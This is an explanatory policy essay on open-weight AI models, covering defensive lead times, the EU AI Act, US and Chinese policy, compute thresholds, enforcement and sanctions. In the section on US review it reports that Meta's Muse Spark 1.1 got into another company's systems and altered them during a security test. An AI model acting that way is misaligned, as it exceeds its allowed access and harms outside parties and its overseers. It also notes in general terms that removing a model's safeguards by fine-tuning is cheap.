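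A project could use GLM-5.3 to attack its own fix before publishing it. At Epoch AI's figure of $1,000 an attempt, checking the 15 flaws that PHP published once each would cost $15,000, which is trivial for Google but a lot for volunteers. Even with free weights, a project has to pay for computing and for someone to write the repair. Developers of closed models could help more by giving small, widely used projects early access along with money and staff. PHP got some of this through an OpenAI programme, which paired it with Calif.

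### Biology

Few biological defences can reach everyone within seven months. Researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, but the first approval based on a large trial still came nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and billions of people then had to be vaccinated. Pilz and colleagues also warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

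Preparing for biological threats therefore requires measures that work against many of them and that governments can start before they know which one is coming. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the closest thing to a software patch, because DNA sellers can adopt it without the public having to do anything. It does little against someone who can get the material another way.

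Warning people is also more dangerous in biosecurity than in computer security. Computer security researchers publish flaws partly so that others will fix them, whereas biosecurity researchers discourage open discussion of weaknesses that may have no fix. *Thoughts on open source AI* mentions Kevin Esvelt, who told nobody about the idea of a gene drive, a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population, until he was sure it favoured defence. AI companies may have to share some test results only with governments, which would leave hospitals and local health agencies less able to prepare.

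Defenders most need to notice the danger early, but that is when the evidence is weakest. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The later laboratory trial found that models of that period gave novices no significant benefit, so the warning may have been too early. But if a government waits for a clear result before starting a five-year vaccine programme, the vaccine will be ready in time only if the capability takes more than five years to become freely available.

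## Should governments restrict the release of weights, and could they?

If a defence against a dangerous capability takes years to build, as a vaccine does, a government might instead try to stop the capability from becoming freely available. The EU, the United States and China have no general ban on publishing weights. People disagree about whether they should ban it for the strongest models, and about whether a ban would work while the best open-weight models come from a rival country.

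### The case for restricting some releases

Seger and colleagues accepted in 2023 that openness had done much more good than harm in software and in most AI development. They wanted to restrict only some highly capable models that they expected to appear soon, because those models might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

Their main argument is that openness helps attackers more with AI than with ordinary software. When programmers publish code, other people can find its flaws, and a repair is usually easy to write and share. Safety flaws in a model take longer to find, often have no simple repair, and persist in every copy whose owner ignores the new version. An attacker with the weights can also disable the safeguards and train the model in dangerous new skills.

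Nobody can reverse a release, which is a reason for caution when the danger is uncertain. A government that wrongly holds back a harmless model for a month can still allow the release afterwards, and only a month of benefits is lost. Seger and colleagues therefore say that some models should stay closed "at least initially", until defences improve.

They also think developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access or giving the public a say in how companies run their models. Developers might not do this voluntarily, so governments could use licences, fines or legal liability for harm. Anthropic now wants compulsory testing and supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Anthropic would benefit commercially if such a rule kept strong free models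 off the market.

### The case for leaving developers free to publish

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is a good argument for open weights, because nobody can cut off a company's access to a model it has already downloaded and runs itself. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Emmanuel Macron warned that month about the harm to European customers if Washington could cut off their AI overnight. The government later withdrew the order, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要* (虎嗅网, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site.

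Most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to train a frontier model, and an article in Just Security points out that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They can adapt an open-weight model to their own language and laws. Openness also helps security teams, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed companies. The cost of a licence matters little to a company with billions in revenue but could keep a small one out. The licensed companies would then have a reason to defend the rule even after its original purpose had gone. A government may therefore find it harder to lift a restriction than Seger and colleagues suggest, which weakens the argument for caution.

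These companies have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers this month to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The two sides mainly disagree about how dangerous the next models will be and whether somebody else would publish an equivalent anyway. If somebody else would, a restriction prevents little harm and has little effect on most users, who can use the other model. The country that restricted its own developers would lose the most, because people elsewhere would build on a rival's technology.

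### Conditions that tighten with ability

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weak models freely and require stronger evidence of safety as models become more capable, rather than choose between open and closed. They mainly object to the lack of a common standard, which lets one company freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A government could fix this by setting the same tests and limits for everyone. But officials would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, with little evidence in fields such as biology. They would also need a way to stop people from using models that failed.

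### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this middle position. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Commission presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty | Open-source model below systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
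|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Required | Required |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not required | Required |

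Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemptions. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a developer loses them if it bans commercial use or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so these rules apply to Chinese developers too.

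None of this forbids publishing a model with systemic risk. The developer has to assess and reduce the risk, and the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises doing this before release because monitoring afterwards is hard. The duty to protect a model from theft makes little sense once anyone can download it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open-weight model, that could mean removing the official download and stopping European companies from hosting it, but people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies. The Commission's capacity is also limited,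 as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

People who alter a model are mostly exempt from these duties, because they count as its developer only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third would cost about $4.6 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, and fine-tuning away a model's refusals costs far less. The rule protects thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also leaves people who remove safeguards outside the EU's model rules.

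Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. How the developer released the system, including whether it was open-source, partly determines what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse. A developer probably wouldn't be liable if someone had to modify its model substantially to bypass good safeguards. The person who used the altered model to make abuse images could still face criminal charges.

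### What the United States has decided

American policy has mostly favoured open weights under both recent presidents. In July 2024, under Joe Biden, NTIA advised the government not to restrict them for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it wanted officials to monitor the risks and be ready to act. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that in January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on some closed models' weights but exempted published ones.

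The Trump administration dropped those controls in May 2025. In July, it published an AI Action Plan that left developers to decide whether to release weights and told agencies to support open models, partly because wide use of these models abroad could give the United States influence.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the review covers. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence for publishing models.

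The order doesn't mention open weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three unnamed people told Politico the review would exempt open-weight models. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might still review one that made a breakthrough. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10. So the exemption was known only from people who had seen or heard about the framework.

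The exemption is harder to defend now than it was in August. In June, the government considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to keep from foreigners. By November, anyone could download Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Even if Moonshot didn't volunteer for an American review, American developers could.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) discusses Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 was closed, and during a security test it got into another company's systems and altered them. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to let Meta skip tests on the new version just because it will publish the weights. Exempting open-weight models from review could even encourage a company to publish a model's weights to avoid one. American officials do test some open-weight models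 after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then they can't prevent the release.

### What China allows

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues say they apply to open and closed models alike, but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. Beijing otherwise favours open models, as Xi showed in July 2026 when he publicly committed to open-source AI.

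According to the commentary on 虎嗅网, Chinese developers also face domestic limits on sending frontier weights abroad. If so, the limits can't be very strict, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro worldwide three months later. But a government that controls exports of other technology could quickly extend those controls to weights.

### Why a fixed compute threshold catches less each year

The EU uses training compute because regulators can know it before a model exists and developers can measure it fairly easily. Unfortunately, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Let C₀ be the compute an ability needs at first, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years,

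compute needed = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

The ability falls below a fixed threshold T after

months = 12 × log(C₀ ÷ T) ÷ log g

With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the earlier estimate that compute requirements fall by a factor of 6 to 13 a year, the results are:

| Compute needed at first | Months to fall below 10²⁵ at 6 times a year | At 13 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 | 3½ |
| 10²⁶ | 15 | 11 |
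| 10²⁷ | 31 | 22 |

These are the times until somebody could train such a model without crossing the threshold, though it may take longer before anyone does. Gemma 2 27B, a GPT-4-level model trained with about a fifth of the threshold, came out 15 months after GPT-4.

The threshold already excludes a model much better than GPT-4, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the earlier assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. That is well under the threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

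The Commission must amend the threshold as technology changes, under the article of the Act reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, whose developers use more compute every year, so the Commission could reasonably raise the threshold. If the aim is instead to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, the Commission should lower it.

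Lowering the threshold would soon bring many more people under regulation. To keep covering models of the same ability for three years, it would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²² at the slower rate. A training run of that size costs about $64,000 in rented chips, so regulators would have to check university departments. The new threshold would also be below 10²³, the Commission's usual minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

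A test of what a model can do, like the one in Trump's order, doesn't have this problem. But developers can run it only once the model is at least partly trained, and if the test is secret they may not know in advance whether the rules will apply to them. It seems best to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer may do. Regulators would still miss a small model that was unexpectedly dangerous, unless somebody tested it for another reason.

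### Could a government enforce a ban?

A government can stop a company within its borders from publishing a model, but that may not delay anyone's access to the capability. If the US government had blocked the release of Amazon's Ergo, criminals could have used K3.1 Pro, which came out four weeks earlier and is generally stronger. The people most affected would have been those who needed an American model.

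Removing a model that is already public is even harder. On a one-gigabit connection, someone could copy the compressed version of K3.1 Pro in about three hours and a 16 GB model in about two minutes. Tony Peng, a journalist whom MacCarthy quotes, says an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

MacCarthy answers that governments ban many things that determined criminals can still get. Most people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, which are subject to American law. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground and put off ordinary users. MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment, and calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea".

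This reply is right about large models but much less convincing about small ones. Most users need a hosting company to run K3.1 Pro, but anyone with a gaming card can run a small enough model without a host. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier and those that fit on a gaming card are about a year behind, a rule on hosts would matter for only five to eight months at each level of ability. Hosts in other countries could shorten that further.

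MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to cooperate with China. The two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. An agreement on weapons or hacking would help only if both governments expected to be worse off without it. It might also need to include other countries whose developers could publish a strong model.

### What governments can still control

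| Point of control | What a government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Require notice and testing before release | Smaller runs reach the same ability later |
| Chips | Limit sales and remote use | Existing weights keep working |
| Hosting companies | Require records, filters and account closures | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| Distillation | Help providers share warnings and block suspicious accounts | Developers keep the text they have collected |
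| Government purchases | Refuse products built on certain models | Criminals don't sell to the government |
| Harmful uses | Investigate and prosecute the people responsible | They may be abroad or impossible to identify |

The United States is relying heavily on chip controls. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from using American chips over the internet.

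The same arithmetic that erodes a threshold limits what chip controls can achieve. If a company has only a fraction of the compute it would otherwise have, better methods make up the difference after

months of delay = 12 × log(compute without controls ÷ compute with them) ÷ log g

Halving a company's training compute delays it by about three to five months, and a 90% cut delays it by 11 to 15 months. The delay is shorter if the company can get better chips or more money. Even three months would give defenders useful time to prepare. But chip shortages may make companies more willing to publish weights, since they lose fewer sales by doing so.

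Hosting rules would reach some attackers, since much of the recorded misuse of open-weight models passes through hosts and resellers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but agrees that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. Requiring these companies to watch for abuse would burden lawful users less than banning the model, though those users would lose some privacy. Someone who needed complete privacy could still run the model at home.

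Closed developers can do a lot about distillation without new laws. Anthropic says its new detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases, and it has started charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic also wants other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers will otherwise move to whichever service is least protected. A government could help providers cooperate, but this would delay open-weight models only to the extent that their developers depend on distillation, which is probably not much.

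Prosecuting harmful uses avoids most of the drawbacks of restricting models. Trump's order directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing hacking and fraud laws against criminals who use AI. These laws apply whether the model was open or closed, and they don't penalize researchers for downloading weights. They work best when police can trace the crime and society can withstand the harm during the investigation. They are a poor safeguard against a deliberate pandemic because prosecution would come far too late.

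### Should the United States sanction Chinese developers?

Some people in Washington want to punish Chinese companies for distilling American models. One option is to add them to the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting controlled technology to them. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government hadn't put any of them on the list for distillation. A week later, China's commerce ministry said it opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

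Sanctions could reduce these companies' income and access to technology and might lead some of them to release fewer models, which is the best argument for using sanctions to reduce misuse. But models already released would remain available, and broad sanctions could mostly hurt American companies that use those models lawfully.

Chinese developers would also have less reason to cooperate. Z.AI's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of hacking material were small, voluntary steps, and a company cut off from Western customers and researchers might not take them. MacCarthy's proposal to make American market access conditional on passing safety tests is better than punishing a company for past distillation, because the company can avoid the penalty by doing something useful. But it would give Washington little influence over a developer that earns almost nothing in the United States.

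Congress is considering narrower measures. A House bill would stop the federal government from buying certain foreign developers' AI models or software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill would ban the military from using listed Chinese models and "derivative models" that other developers have fine-tuned or distilled from them. Neither was law when Zhou described them in October. Keeping a rival's model out of military systems is reasonable on security grounds, but the derivative rule could be hard to apply. For example, Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning Inkling, and officials would have to decide whether that makes Inkling a derivative.

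In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) would rather have the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. Some American companies are already building alternatives to Chinese models. Reflection AI, a startup backed by Nvidia, released its first open-weight model in October, and Amazon followed with Ergo. These could win over lawful users who now choose Chinese models for their low price and quality, but criminals can still pick whichever model refuses the fewest requests.
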